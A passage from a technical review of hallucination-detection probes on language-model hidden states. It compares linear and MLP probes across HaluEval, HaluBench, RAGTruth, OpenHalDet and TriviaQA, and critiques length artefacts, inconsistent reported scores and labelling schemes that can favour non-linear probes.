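*MultiHaluDet* (2026), which combines hidden states from many layers, reports an AUROC of about 0.985 on HaluEval. On the benchmark's questions, that would be only 0.01 higher than the AUROC obtained from six features of the answer's wording. Aiersilan's linear and MLP probes tied with near-perfect scores on those questions, but both could have scored that well mostly by detecting long answers, so the tie is weak evidence about how truth is represented.

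A high score doesn't prove that a probe uses the artefact either, because a probe that detected only truth would also score well. The two explanations predict different results when the cues favour the wrong answer. Namjoo and colleagues built a 131-question test in which the false answer has features typical of true ones, such as an opening negation, and the true answer is a bare assertion. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA was right only 26.7% of the time, so it must have relied heavily on the cues. After training on 476 of the 790 TruthfulQA pairs, chosen so that the six features barely separated true from false, it was right 45.0% of the time.

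In another test, Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran their own detector on HaluEval questions with answers the model had generated itself, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They attribute most of the original score to the artefact. But the new test also replaced ChatGPT's deliberate fabrications with the model's own mistakes, which are harder to detect, so the drop combines two effects.

Generated answers contain shortcuts too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that wrong generated answers also tend to be longer, and that simple length statistics often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. The question can also reveal the label. A model can get many yes-or-no questions right by luck, so a detector may learn to predict "correct" whenever the question is yes-or-no. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) identifies such questions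 in HaluEval and two other datasets.

### DRIFT and two simpler probes

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, DRIFT (an unrelated detector has the same name), is based on the idea that hallucinations can be detected from how hidden states change between layers. It averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens at each of four layers, giving one vector per layer. For each of the six pairs of layers, it computes the difference between the two vectors, their cosine similarity and the distance between them. Logistic regression then uses these features to classify the answer.

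The differences contain nothing that the four vectors don't already contain. Any weighted sum of them can be rewritten as

$$\sum_{a<b} w_{ab}\cdot(h_b - h_a) = \sum_{l=1}^{4} u_l \cdot h_l, \qquad \sum_{l=1}^{4} u_l = 0$$

Logistic regression on the four concatenated vectors could learn the same weights $u_l$ without having to make them sum to zero. Because of that constraint, DRIFT's differences can't capture anything that is the same at all four layers. The only new inputs DRIFT adds are the six cosines and six distances, which make up 12 of its 49,164 inputs for Llama-3.3-70B.

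DRIFT-concat, the paper's ablation, tests this by concatenating the averaged hidden states from three of the four layers without taking differences. The third probe in the comparison is the paper's version of SAPLMA, a logistic regression on the last token at one layer. The literature review places this probe at the model's last layer, but the methods section describes choosing the layer by cross-validation. For Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA, the chosen layer was apparently layer 56 of 80.

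| Probe | HaluBench, Llama-3.3-70B | HaluBench, 12-model mean | TruthfulQA, Llama-3.3-70B | TruthfulQA, 12-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.915 | 0.879 | 0.729 | 0.669 |
| DRIFT-concat | 0.911 | 0.883 | 0.737 | 0.718 |
| SAPLMA (one layer) | 0.911 | 0.879 | 0.751 | 0.706 |

On HaluBench, a collection of questions with source passages, the three probes are effectively tied. DRIFT scored 0.915, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.889 to 0.938, so a difference of 0.004 is too small to rank the probes. On TruthfulQA, the one-layer probe beat DRIFT for 11 of the 12 models. It is also about ten times faster once the hidden states are available, taking 111 milliseconds per item compared with 1,191 for DRIFT.

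This kind of multi-layer detector has no advantage over a single-layer one. This is the most reliable result in the paper, because the three probes were tested on the same data and the algebra explains why taking differences doesn't help. All three probes are linear apart from DRIFT's 12 extra inputs, so the comparison doesn't test whether a neural network would do better.

The TruthfulQA scores are also low. A classifier that used only six features of the answers' wording, and never saw the question, scored 0.715 on nearly the same set of answers, and the average one-layer probe did no better. Linear probes in the studies by Lee and colleagues and by Aiersilan scored above 0.9 on TruthfulQA with much smaller models. The studies used different selections of answers, but a gap this large suggests that the *PARALLAX* probes were poorly fitted or that the other two studies had an easier test.

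The probes needed few labels to reach their usual scores. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best results with 250 labelled answers. On HaluBench, the best single detector did about as well with 20 labels as with 400. Hidden states have thousands of entries, so learning from so few labels suggests a large and simple difference between the classes. Answer length is an obvious candidate.

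### The more elaborate detectors

Most of the other methods did far worse on HaluBench. INSIDE, which measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers vary, scored 0.50, and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54. HalluShift, which uses one cosine similarity between two layers, scored 0.31. HaloScope and three other methods each scored 0.67. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe several of these methods as near chance, scoring 0.49 to 0.62, but in their table some score above that range and HalluShift scores well below it.

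Many of the weaker methods don't learn from truth labels, so their lower scores partly reflect the lack of supervision. ACT is an exception. The paper describes it as logistic regression on concatenated hidden states, trained with labels. That description also fits DRIFT-concat, yet ACT scored 0.62 and DRIFT-concat 0.911. The gap must come from implementation details, and similar details could have lowered the scores of other methods. For instance, the paper's version of HaloScope is a reconstruction-error score and omits the classifier that Du and colleagues trained as the final step.

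Some elaborate methods did fairly well. HaMI, which learns from several sampled responses, scored 0.87, and a probe on how much activations vary across ten samples scored 0.82. The highest score, 0.97, went to another of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's methods, which compares hidden states just before and after the answer. They marked this result as validated in one table but left it out of the row of best scores in another. The method is a logistic regression, so its score doesn't show an advantage for non-linear detection.

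### Scores that disagree

The paper reports several different scores for DRIFT on the same dataset and model. One table gives the main results, another reports a check of the highest scores for artefacts, and a third shows how well DRIFT transfers between datasets. The diagonal of the transfer table, where the training and test datasets are the same, should match the main results.

| Dataset | Main results | Artefact check | Transfer diagonal |
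|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.910 | 0.640 |
| MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.890 | 0.401 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 | None | 0.595 |
| RAGTruth | 0.47 | None | 0.437 |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.915 | 0.804 |

The HaluEval score of 0.640 is close to the 0.62 that DRIFT scored on generated answers, so the transfer table may come from a different version of the data, but that wouldn't explain why the other diagonal scores are also lower. The regularisation strength is also uncertain, because the methods section describes choosing $C$ by cross-validation, while the reproducibility appendix gives a fixed value of 1.0, which is a weak penalty for a probe with tens of thousands of inputs and 400 training examples.

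The text control's reported score on HaluBench is also inconsistent. It is about 0.50 in a diagram, which would mean that wording carries no information about the label, but 0.77 in the results table. The artefact check uses the higher figure, since it reports DRIFT's 0.915 as 0.144 above the control. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT is only 0.04 above the control, so the authors should have flagged that score under their own rule, but they didn't.

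### Who wrote the answers?

Hussain and Kantarcioglu divide their datasets into two groups. They say that both the correct and the hallucinated answer appear in the prompt in four of them, including HaluEval, and that the model responds freely in the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth. The papers that introduced the datasets contradict much of this.

In HaluEval's standard test, Li, Cheng and colleagues showed the model either the right or the hallucinated answer to each question, picked at random, and asked it to judge that answer. They showed ChatGPT the correct answer as well only in a side experiment, where its accuracy on questions fell from 62.6% to 49.2%. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu put both answers in one prompt, they created that artefact themselves, and it doesn't affect studies that use the standard test, although the difference in length still does.

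In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) assembled HaluBench from existing datasets, and its answers didn't come from the models in *PARALLAX*. For four of its six parts, they took correct answers and had GPT-4o alter some of them slightly so that they contradicted the source. A fifth part is 900 stored responses from RAGTruth. Namjoo and colleagues found that the largest part, 10,000 of the 14,900 items, was copied word for word from HaluEval with its original labels. Their six features score 0.971 on those items.

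A random sample of HaluBench would therefore be about two-thirds HaluEval questions, including the difference in length that Hussain and Kantarcioglu wanted to avoid. This probably explains why DRIFT transferred better from HaluEval to HaluBench, with a score of 0.725, than between any other two datasets. It also makes it very odd that the one-layer probe scored 0.91 on HaluBench but only 0.54 on HaluEval. A different prompt format for HaluEval might explain this, but it means that neither score cleanly measures truth detection.

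*RAGTruth* (2024) is a better test of real errors, but those errors come from models other than the one being tested. It contains nearly 18,000 responses that models wrote from retrieved documents, with the unsupported words marked by human annotators. *LUMINA* (2025) lists these models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, none of which is among the twelve models in *PARALLAX*. The human labels apply only to the stored responses, so Llama-3.3-70B must have been processing text that other models had written.

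### The failure on RAGTruth

On RAGTruth, DRIFT scored 0.471 and SAPLMA 0.465, slightly worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all 22 methods fall between 0.43 and 0.57 and conclude that RAGTruth is an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use activations. But in their results table, PRISM, a probe that uses a prompt about truth, scores 0.39, and the probe on variation across ten samples scores 0.78. Even with only 100 test items, 0.78 would be more than four standard errors above chance.

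The paper doesn't discuss the 0.78 figure, so readers can't tell from the paper alone whether it is correct. If it is, the only detector that worked on RAGTruth needs ten extra samples per response, and the paper's case for simple probes fails on its hardest dataset. If the figure is an error, all the methods failed on RAGTruth.

Later results show that a linear probe can do well on RAGTruth. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained logistic regression on 15,090 labelled responses and tested it on 2,700 others. It scored between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on which of four models supplied the hidden states. *PARALLAX* used about 400 training responses, so its near-chance scores reflect its set-up rather than a limit on what activations contain.

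Regularisation made a large difference even with 15,090 labels. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the response at a middle layer. With the default $C$ of 1.0 and every entry of the hidden state, the probe fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.786–0.851 on the test data. Compressing the hidden state to its 512 main directions of variation raised the score to 0.879–0.894. Keeping all the entries and tuning $C$ instead gave 0.886–0.900. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' results on supplied answers.

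The pooled scores overstate how well the probe recognises unsupported claims. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so a probe could score higher by recognising which model wrote a response. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's responses separately, the best probe averaged 0.857 instead of 0.894. Response length explains less of the overstatement. Length alone scores 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's score just to 0.881.

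The probe did better when combined with a more complex detector, LettuceDetect, a text model with 396 million parameters trained to mark unsupported passages. LettuceDetect scored 0.864 by itself, and averaging its score with the probe's gave 0.924, which is 0.030 better than the probe alone. LettuceDetect was slightly better than the probe on text written from structured data (0.897 against 0.880), but the probe was much better on summaries (0.838 against 0.746). Rathmayr and colleagues didn't test a non-linear probe on the same hidden states.

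### What a probe reads in another model's activations

Rathmayr and colleagues took their hidden states from observers, their term for models that did not write the responses being checked. An observer reads the source documents, the question and the finished response in one pass, and the probe classifies the resulting hidden states. One probe can therefore check responses from any model, including one whose activations are private.

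The researchers say they know of no earlier probe of this kind, but O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had already built one in *A Single Direction of Truth*. They trained linear probes on Gemma 2 models reading news articles followed by continuations from GPT-4.1, some faithful and some with an invented detail. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.99 on one news dataset and 0.97 on another. On stories with a logically contradictory last sentence, it was 0.75, compared with 0.66 for a measure of overlapping words. The probe's lead over a word-based baseline was smaller on this test, which was designed to have few obvious cues, so the news scores may partly reflect how GPT-4.1 wrote the false details.

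An observer has no access to the writer's knowledge or uncertainty. Its hidden states can only reflect the text and the observer's own knowledge, so a probe that works on them must be detecting something like a mismatch between the response and its source, or a feature of the wording that correlates with such mismatches. Such a probe can work even if the writer never represented its error.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested whether the probe depends on having seen a writer's style before. They left one of the six writers and all of the test prompts out of training. The score changed by only 0.003 on average, though the effect varied between writers by up to about 0.02. The probe also scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval questions without training on them, but this is weaker evidence because answer length almost separates the classes in that dataset.

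Each observer's hidden states contained more usable information than its answer when asked. When the researchers asked each observer whether the response contained anything unsupported, the probability it gave to "Yes" had an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same model. They used a single untuned prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap. The probe also had 15,090 labelled examples of what the annotators counted as unsupported, while the prompted model had none.

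These results change how to interpret *PARALLAX*, whose models were observers on HaluBench and RAGTruth. Its high scores on HaluBench therefore can't show that a model's activations reveal its own mistakes. To measure what the writer's activations add, researchers would need to train the same probe on the writer's hidden states and on an observer's, using the same responses. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and couldn't have made it for the two GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't release their activations.

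## Sixteen detectors on answers the models wrote themselves

Many of the answers in *PARALLAX* came from people or other models. OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li, Fang and colleagues, instead tests each detector on answers written by the same model whose activations the detector reads. Classifiers trained on labelled answers and full hidden states did best, while several more elaborate designs did little better than guessing. The benchmark has no well-tuned linear probe, so it doesn't show whether the neural networks near the top needed to be non-linear to do well. Other experiments from 2026 suggest that activations can add little to what a trained detector learns from the model's outputs.

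### One set of answers for every detector

Li, Fang and colleagues collected 17 datasets. Eight contain general questions, and the rest cover retrieved documents, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. The four main models are Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each model answers every question once, and an automated judge labels the answer. All sixteen detectors (counting two versions of SelfCheckGPT as one) are tested on these same answers and labels. Methods that compare several answers use the same five extra samples. Trained detectors learn from 60% of the answers in a dataset, and AUROC is calculated on a separate 20%.

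This is much fairer than comparing published figures, but some of the scores are imprecise. For Llama-3.2-3B, the test set has only 154 answers on TruthfulQA and 33 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The benchmark also chooses the direction of each detector's score on the test set, and none of its AUROCs is below 50. (It reports AUROC as a percentage.) This flatters weak detectors. With $n_1$ hallucinated and $n_0$ correct answers, the AUROC of a random detector has a standard deviation of

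$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

For 33 answers split almost evenly, that is about 10 points. If every score below 50 is reversed, random guessing averages about 58.

### How the white-box detectors work

To train a semantic entropy probe, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

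$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. Kossen and colleagues divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained logistic regression to predict each question's group from a hidden state. This requires no truth labels, but a model that makes the same mistake all ten times also has an entropy of 0, so training treats that mistake like a confident correct answer. Kossen and colleagues found that these probes transferred to new datasets better than probes trained on correctness but did worse than methods that sample several answers to every question.

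EigenScore, the measure used by INSIDE, does need those samples. It averages the hidden states in each sampled answer to get one vector per answer, then computes the covariance matrix of these vectors. It adds a small constant to the matrix's diagonal and averages the logarithms of the resulting singular values. The score rises as the answers spread further apart in activation space, and it requires no training.

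MIND joins the hidden state of the answer's last token with the average hidden state over the whole answer, and classifies the result with an MLP. PRISM also uses an MLP, but puts the answer into a prompt about whether the answer is true before recording the hidden state, so that truth has more influence on the activations.

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) discards most of the hidden state and keeps a measure of how it changes. Each layer adds two updates to a token's hidden state. Attention brings in information from other tokens, while a feed-forward network mainly adds knowledge stored in the model's weights. For each token, the method compares two distributions over the tokens in the text. The first is how much the token attends to each of them, and the second is how strongly the token's update points towards each one's hidden state. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence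 between the distributions, which is zero when they match. A low score suggests that attention drove the update, and a high score suggests that the feed-forward network did. Averaging the scores over tokens gives one number per layer, and a small MLP uses these numbers to classify the answer.

### The benchmark's versions of these methods

The appendix shows that some classifiers in OpenHalDet differ from the originals they are named after. SAPLMA is still an MLP, so its scores aren't direct evidence about linear probes. MIND originally generated its own training labels, but Li, Fang and colleagues trained it on the judge's labels because the original procedure didn't suit all their tasks.

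The semantic entropy probe matters most here. The appendix describes a logistic regression trained to separate hallucinated answers from correct ones without using entropy, which would make it an ordinary linear probe. Its inputs are two hidden states, one from just before the answer and one from its end. But a summary table in the same appendix lists semantic entropy as the training signal, and the table of computing requirements includes five sampled answers for the probe. This leaves some doubt about which version produced the main results.

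### Results on question answering

The table gives average AUROC over the eight question-answering datasets. Perplexity is high when the model gave low probability to its own words. Self-evaluation means asking the model whether its answer is correct.

| Detector | Classifier | Truth labels in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | MLP | Yes | 82.0 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
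| SAPLMA | MLP | Yes | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Logistic regression | Yes, per appendix | 81.0 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| MIND | MLP | Yes | 77.5 | 78.4 | 75.4 | 78.3 |
| Perplexity | None | No | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Self-evaluation | None | No | 71.6 | 68.5 | 76.9 | 73.9 |
| EigenScore | None | No | 62.0 | 64.5 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| ICR Probe | MLP | Yes | 60.7 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 60.3 |
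| HaloScope | Logistic regression | To choose settings | 60.6 | 60.9 | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| CCS | Linear | To choose the sign | 55.5 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 61.7 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the logistic regression tied with SAPLMA's neural network and came within a point of PRISM. On Qwen3-8B, it was 16 points behind SAPLMA. That gap is weak evidence for non-linear structure, because the two detectors read different hidden states and the logistic regression was poorly set up. It had 8,192 inputs on Llama-3.1-8B, and the appendix doesn't mention tuning scikit-learn's default penalty, which Lee and colleagues found far too weak for even a single hidden state. On the seven datasets that Li, Fang and colleagues also ran with Llama-3.3-70B, the logistic regression beat SAPLMA, averaging 77.8 to 75.7, although MIND (79.6) and PRISM (79.1) did better than both.

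Part of the Qwen3-8B ranking depends on very few answers. The detectors' scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, are nearly all multiples of 1/64. This implies that the test set had only about 64 possible pairs of a correct and a hallucinated answer, and therefore probably fewer than 70 answers. SAPLMA scored 95.3 there, and MIND scored 57.8. Without HotpotQA, SAPLMA's lead over MIND shrinks from 5.5 points to 0.9, and self-evaluation drops from second place to fourth, behind PRISM.

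HaloScope's figures also look unreliable. They are identical to two decimal places for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on nine of the 17 datasets, which is very unlikely for two different models. At least one column probably contains copied values.

### Labels matter, but so does the input

On Llama-3.1-8B, the four detectors trained on truth labels and full hidden states score between 77.5 and 82.0. EigenScore, HaloScope and CCS, which make little or no use of labels, score between 55.5 and 62.0. Much of that gap probably comes from the labels, so it is weak evidence about which architecture is better. But a detector can score fairly well without labels, as perplexity does at 76.0.

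Labels and a neural network aren't enough for a high score either. ICR Probe used both but scored 60.7. Its classifier receives only one number per layer, or 32 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, while SAPLMA's receives a hidden state with 4,096 entries.

Zhang and colleagues had reported the opposite result. In their tests, ICR Probe beat SAPLMA in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On four datasets with Llama-3-8B, ICR Probe averaged 76.4 and SAPLMA 74.2. In OpenHalDet, on datasets with the same names and Llama-3.1-8B, ICR Probe averages 59.9 and SAPLMA 84.4. The models and labelling differ, but those differences seem unlikely to lower one detector's average by 16 points and raise the other's by 10. More likely, the original paper used a weak SAPLMA baseline, the benchmark implemented ICR Probe incorrectly, or both. Lee and colleagues also got a low score from ICR Probe, though they tested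 it on supplied answers.

OpenHalDet did not test the Truthfulness Separator Vector or any other learned steering vector, so its results can't confirm or refute Park and colleagues' claim that steering beats an ordinary probe on generated answers.

### Science, code and tool use

The ranking changes considerably outside question answering. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | Science | Code | Tool use | Summaries |
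|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 80.5 | 67.8 | 87.5 | 67.7 |
| MIND | 79.2 | 64.0 | 92.2 | 61.8 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 76.2 | 68.4 | 87.8 | 64.8 |
| CCS | 74.8 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| ICR Probe | 73.9 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 58.1 |
| SAPLMA | 69.9 | 71.2 | 93.2 | 66.6 |
| Perplexity | 64.5 | 63.8 | 83.2 | 64.4 |
| EigenScore | 51.3 | 72.1 | 62.2 | 50.8 |

Some of these changes are probably noise. ICR Probe beats SAPLMA on science here but scores only 54.7 on the same task with Llama-3.2-3B. EigenScore is the best detector for code on Llama-3.1-8B but scores 53.7 on Qwen3-14B. The code average gives the tiny HumanEval test set as much weight as a larger one. For Llama-3.2-3B, SAPLMA's HumanEval score of 77.8 has a 95% confidence interval of 56 to 94.

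For all four models, either SAPLMA or MIND is the best detector on tool use, where the model has to choose a tool and write the call correctly. MIND scores between 79.2 and 81.0 on science for every model. No detector reaches 70 on summaries for any model.

### Cost

Li, Fang and colleagues measured how long each detector took to process up to 100 examples with Llama-3.2-3B, including preparing its inputs. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds, SAPLMA 4.6, PRISM 4.8, ICR Probe 13 and MIND 84. Self-evaluation took 174 seconds because the model has to write a judgement. EigenScore, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy took between 434 and 444 seconds, almost all of it spent generating five extra answers per question. On question answering, these three methods did no better than a trained probe that was nearly 100 times faster.

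The semantic entropy probe has the longest listed time, 453 seconds. This is misleading for anyone who wants to use one, because Kossen and colleagues' design samples answers only during training. SAR also compares five sampled answers, but its listed time is 5.1 seconds, which evidently leaves out the sampling.

The runs with at most 100 examples per dataset also give a rough idea of what happens when labels are scarce. Each trained detector had about 60 examples to learn from. SAPLMA's average AUROC on the four datasets in these runs was 58.3, against 77.3 for perplexity. With the full training sets, the averages on the same datasets are 72.5 for SAPLMA and 67.3 for perplexity. Perplexity needs no training, so its 10-point change shows how noisy these small tests are. Still, an MLP that takes a hidden state as input is a poor choice when there are only 60 labels.

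### Do activations add anything to the outputs?

SAPLMA, a trained classifier, beats perplexity, an untrained score, by five points on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that lead could disappear if the output-based detector were also trained on labels.

The same problem affects a much larger gap that Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They computed a difference-in-means direction from the right and wrong answers to 50 multiple-choice questions, then picked the answer to each new question that scored highest along it. Compared with picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability per token, this raised accuracy from 28.7% to 80.4% on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 61.1% with Qwen-2.5-1.5B. For detecting individual wrong answers to those science questions,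 the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability.

The direction was taken from 50 labelled questions, while the baseline used none. The baseline also scored each option without showing the model the others. In the three smallest models, a direction taken from TruthfulQA raised accuracy on that dataset by 38 to 45 points, but one taken from the school science questions raised it by only 5 to 13. Most of the larger gain therefore came from something specific to TruthfulQA, which could include the way its answers are written.

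Armstrong and colleagues also trained logistic regression on the hidden states from the same 50 questions. The mean direction came within 2.1 percentage points of it for every model and task, so fitting the weights gained almost nothing with so few labels. The researchers conclude that the mean captures all the discriminative information in the examples, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because both methods are linear. The direction didn't help with free generation. Using it to choose among five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice.

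The question alone can account for much of a probe's success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a hidden-state probe with baselines that use prompt features such as the question's category. The models answered 62% of questions correctly in one category and under 20% in another. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the strongest baseline, a difference within the noise. On obscure questions, it was 2.5 points less accurate than that baseline.

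Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong baseline that detects errors without reading hidden states. It combines five logistic regressions, which use the answer's identity, its format, its text, the prompt, and a set of confidence measures that includes token probabilities and agreement between samples. They then added a sixth that reads a hidden state, and measured how much AUROC rose. One task was to recall the official identifier of a computer-security weakness or attack technique, where an invented identifier counted as an error. The other was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

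| Model | Task | Prompt and outputs | Hidden state alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 |

On recall, a hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.94 but added less than 0.002 to the baseline for Qwen. The task left little room for improvement, because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 and the same identifiers could appear in both training and test data. The multiple-choice results are more informative. The hidden state added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, although the gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the baseline used the model's whole response instead of just the chosen option.

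More complex classifiers didn't extract more from these hidden states. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, an MLP scored 0.783 by itself and added only 0.005 to the baseline, while boosted decision trees scored 0.809 and added 0.023. Logistic regression beat both on each measure. On recall, the trees alone scored higher than logistic regression alone (0.959 against 0.948 after wider tuning), but each added 0.002 to the baseline.

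Activations may be useful mainly for catching errors that the model makes confidently. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would guess the next token of a Wikipedia article. This target differs from truth, but it allows a precise test of how much the probe's signal overlaps with the model's outputs. Across 14 models, controlling mainly for the probability of the model's top guess removed 60% of the correlation between the probe's score and the model's error. The remaining signal was of some use in question answering. With 20% of answers flagged, a probe trained only on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of the errors that output confidence had missed.

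## A test in which non-linear probes beat linear ones

Most of the fairer comparisons so far found that a neural network gains little over a well-fitted linear probe. Bhandari and colleagues, however, found that an MLP beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on answers that three small models wrote themselves, even though the linear probe had far more training data than in earlier studies. The gap is real, but it arose under an unusual labelling scheme that can make a linear signal look non-linear, so it is weak evidence that detecting errors requires a non-linear probe.

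### Asking whether a word fits

Bhandari and colleagues added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that label was correct, so that cues such as answer length would not help.

| Model's answer | Added word | Does the word fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "True" | Yes |
| Right | "False" | No |
| Wrong | "True" | No |
| Wrong | "False" | Yes |

Each answer appears once with each word, so it contributes one item to each class. Short answers and easy questions are therefore equally common in both classes, even if right answers tend to be short. The four cases are also equally frequent, so the added word alone doesn't predict the class.

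The test used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each model answered 20,000 TriviaQA questions 32 times, and the researchers discarded duplicate answers. This gave 643,000 training items for Gemma and about 1.22 million for each of the others. An answer counted as correct if it roughly matched the reference text.

The probes took the hidden state at the added word as input. The MLP had three hidden layers, with 256, 64 and 32 units, and the linear probes were logistic regression, difference-in-means and LDA. For all four methods, the researchers chose the probe's layer using separate TriviaQA questions and kept that layer for every test.

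### Results on familiar and new questions

On new TriviaQA questions, the MLP scored 0.759 for Gemma, 0.687 for Llama and 0.732 for Qwen. LDA, the best linear probe, scored 0.711, 0.610 and 0.632. Each test set has more than 5,000 items, so chance can't explain these gaps.

The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to questions from HaluEval and from PopQA, a dataset about obscure people and things. The models wrote their own answers here too, so the length difference in HaluEval's supplied answers doesn't affect this test.

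| Model | Probe | TriviaQA (validation) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MLP | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Gemma-2-2B | LDA | 0.767 | 0.703 | 0.558 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.667 | Not significant |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference-in-means | 0.657 | 0.616 | Not significant |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MLP | 0.763 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LDA | 0.656 | 0.630 | 0.661 |
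| Llama-3.2-3B | Logistic regression | 0.625 | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference-in-means | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.589 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MLP | 0.792 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LDA | 0.696 | 0.643 | 0.595 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.612 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Difference-in-means | 0.541 | 0.671 | 0.672 |

The MLP came first in five of the six transfer tests, but two of those wins were narrow. For Qwen on HaluEval, it led difference-in-means by 0.007. For Llama on PopQA, it led LDA by 0.016 on only 1,420 items, and tuning LDA's shrinkage halved that lead.

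In the sixth test, Qwen on PopQA, all three linear probes beat the MLP. Difference-in-means beat it by about 0.10, although it had been barely better than guessing on TriviaQA. Part of the reason may be that Qwen asked for clarification in 15.6% of its PopQA responses, compared with about 1% on TriviaQA, and the text matching counted these requests as wrong answers. Such responses were rare in the MLP's training data. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama asked for clarification even more often (21.7%) and its difference-in-means probe reached only 0.589.

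### Was the linear probe badly estimated?

Lee and colleagues had argued that a non-linear probe can appear to beat LDA because LDA's covariance matrix is hard to estimate. Their largest training set had fewer than five items per entry of the hidden state, whereas Bhandari and colleagues had between 280 and 600. Going from 20,000 training items to the full set raised LDA's score for Qwen from 0.599 to 0.632, which closed only a quarter of its gap to the MLP. For Llama, it closed 41% of the gap.

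These item counts overstate the variety of the data, because all the items come from 20,000 questions. That is only six to ten questions per entry, so LDA could still have fitted accidental patterns in them. The shrinkage check makes this unlikely. The researchers tried 15 shrinkage strengths and picked the one that worked best on new questions, but this changed the test scores by at most 0.01. If LDA had been overfitting the training questions, stronger shrinkage should have raised its scores much more.

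At the same layer of Qwen, logistic regression scored 0.652 on validation, compared with 0.696 for LDA. Two linear methods should nearly agree with this much data, so the optimiser for logistic regression may have stopped too early. This doesn't affect the main result, which uses LDA as the linear baseline.

Poor covariance estimates therefore don't explain the gap. The MLP found something that LDA couldn't, but it may have been something the labels created.

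### Why the labels can defeat a linear probe

Whether the added word fits depends on both the word and whether the answer before it is right. Neither fact alone predicts the label. This is an exclusive-or problem, in which the label depends on whether two yes-or-no facts match.

Let $c$ be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let $t$ be +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The word fits when $ct = 1$. Suppose the model stores the two facts along separate directions, $u$ and $v$, and simply adds them to an average state $m$:

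$$x = m + c\,u + t\,v$$

Correctness is perfectly linear here, because a weighted sum along $u$ separates right answers from wrong ones. The four possible hidden states are:

| Answer | Added word | Hidden state | Does the word fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "True" | $m + u + v$ | Yes |
| Wrong | "False" | $m - u - v$ | Yes |
| Right | "False" | $m + u - v$ | No |
| Wrong | "True" | $m - u + v$ | No |

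The average of the first two states is $m$, and so is the average of the last two. With equal class averages, logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess, and difference-in-means and LDA have no direction to use. A small MLP can solve the problem with two units:
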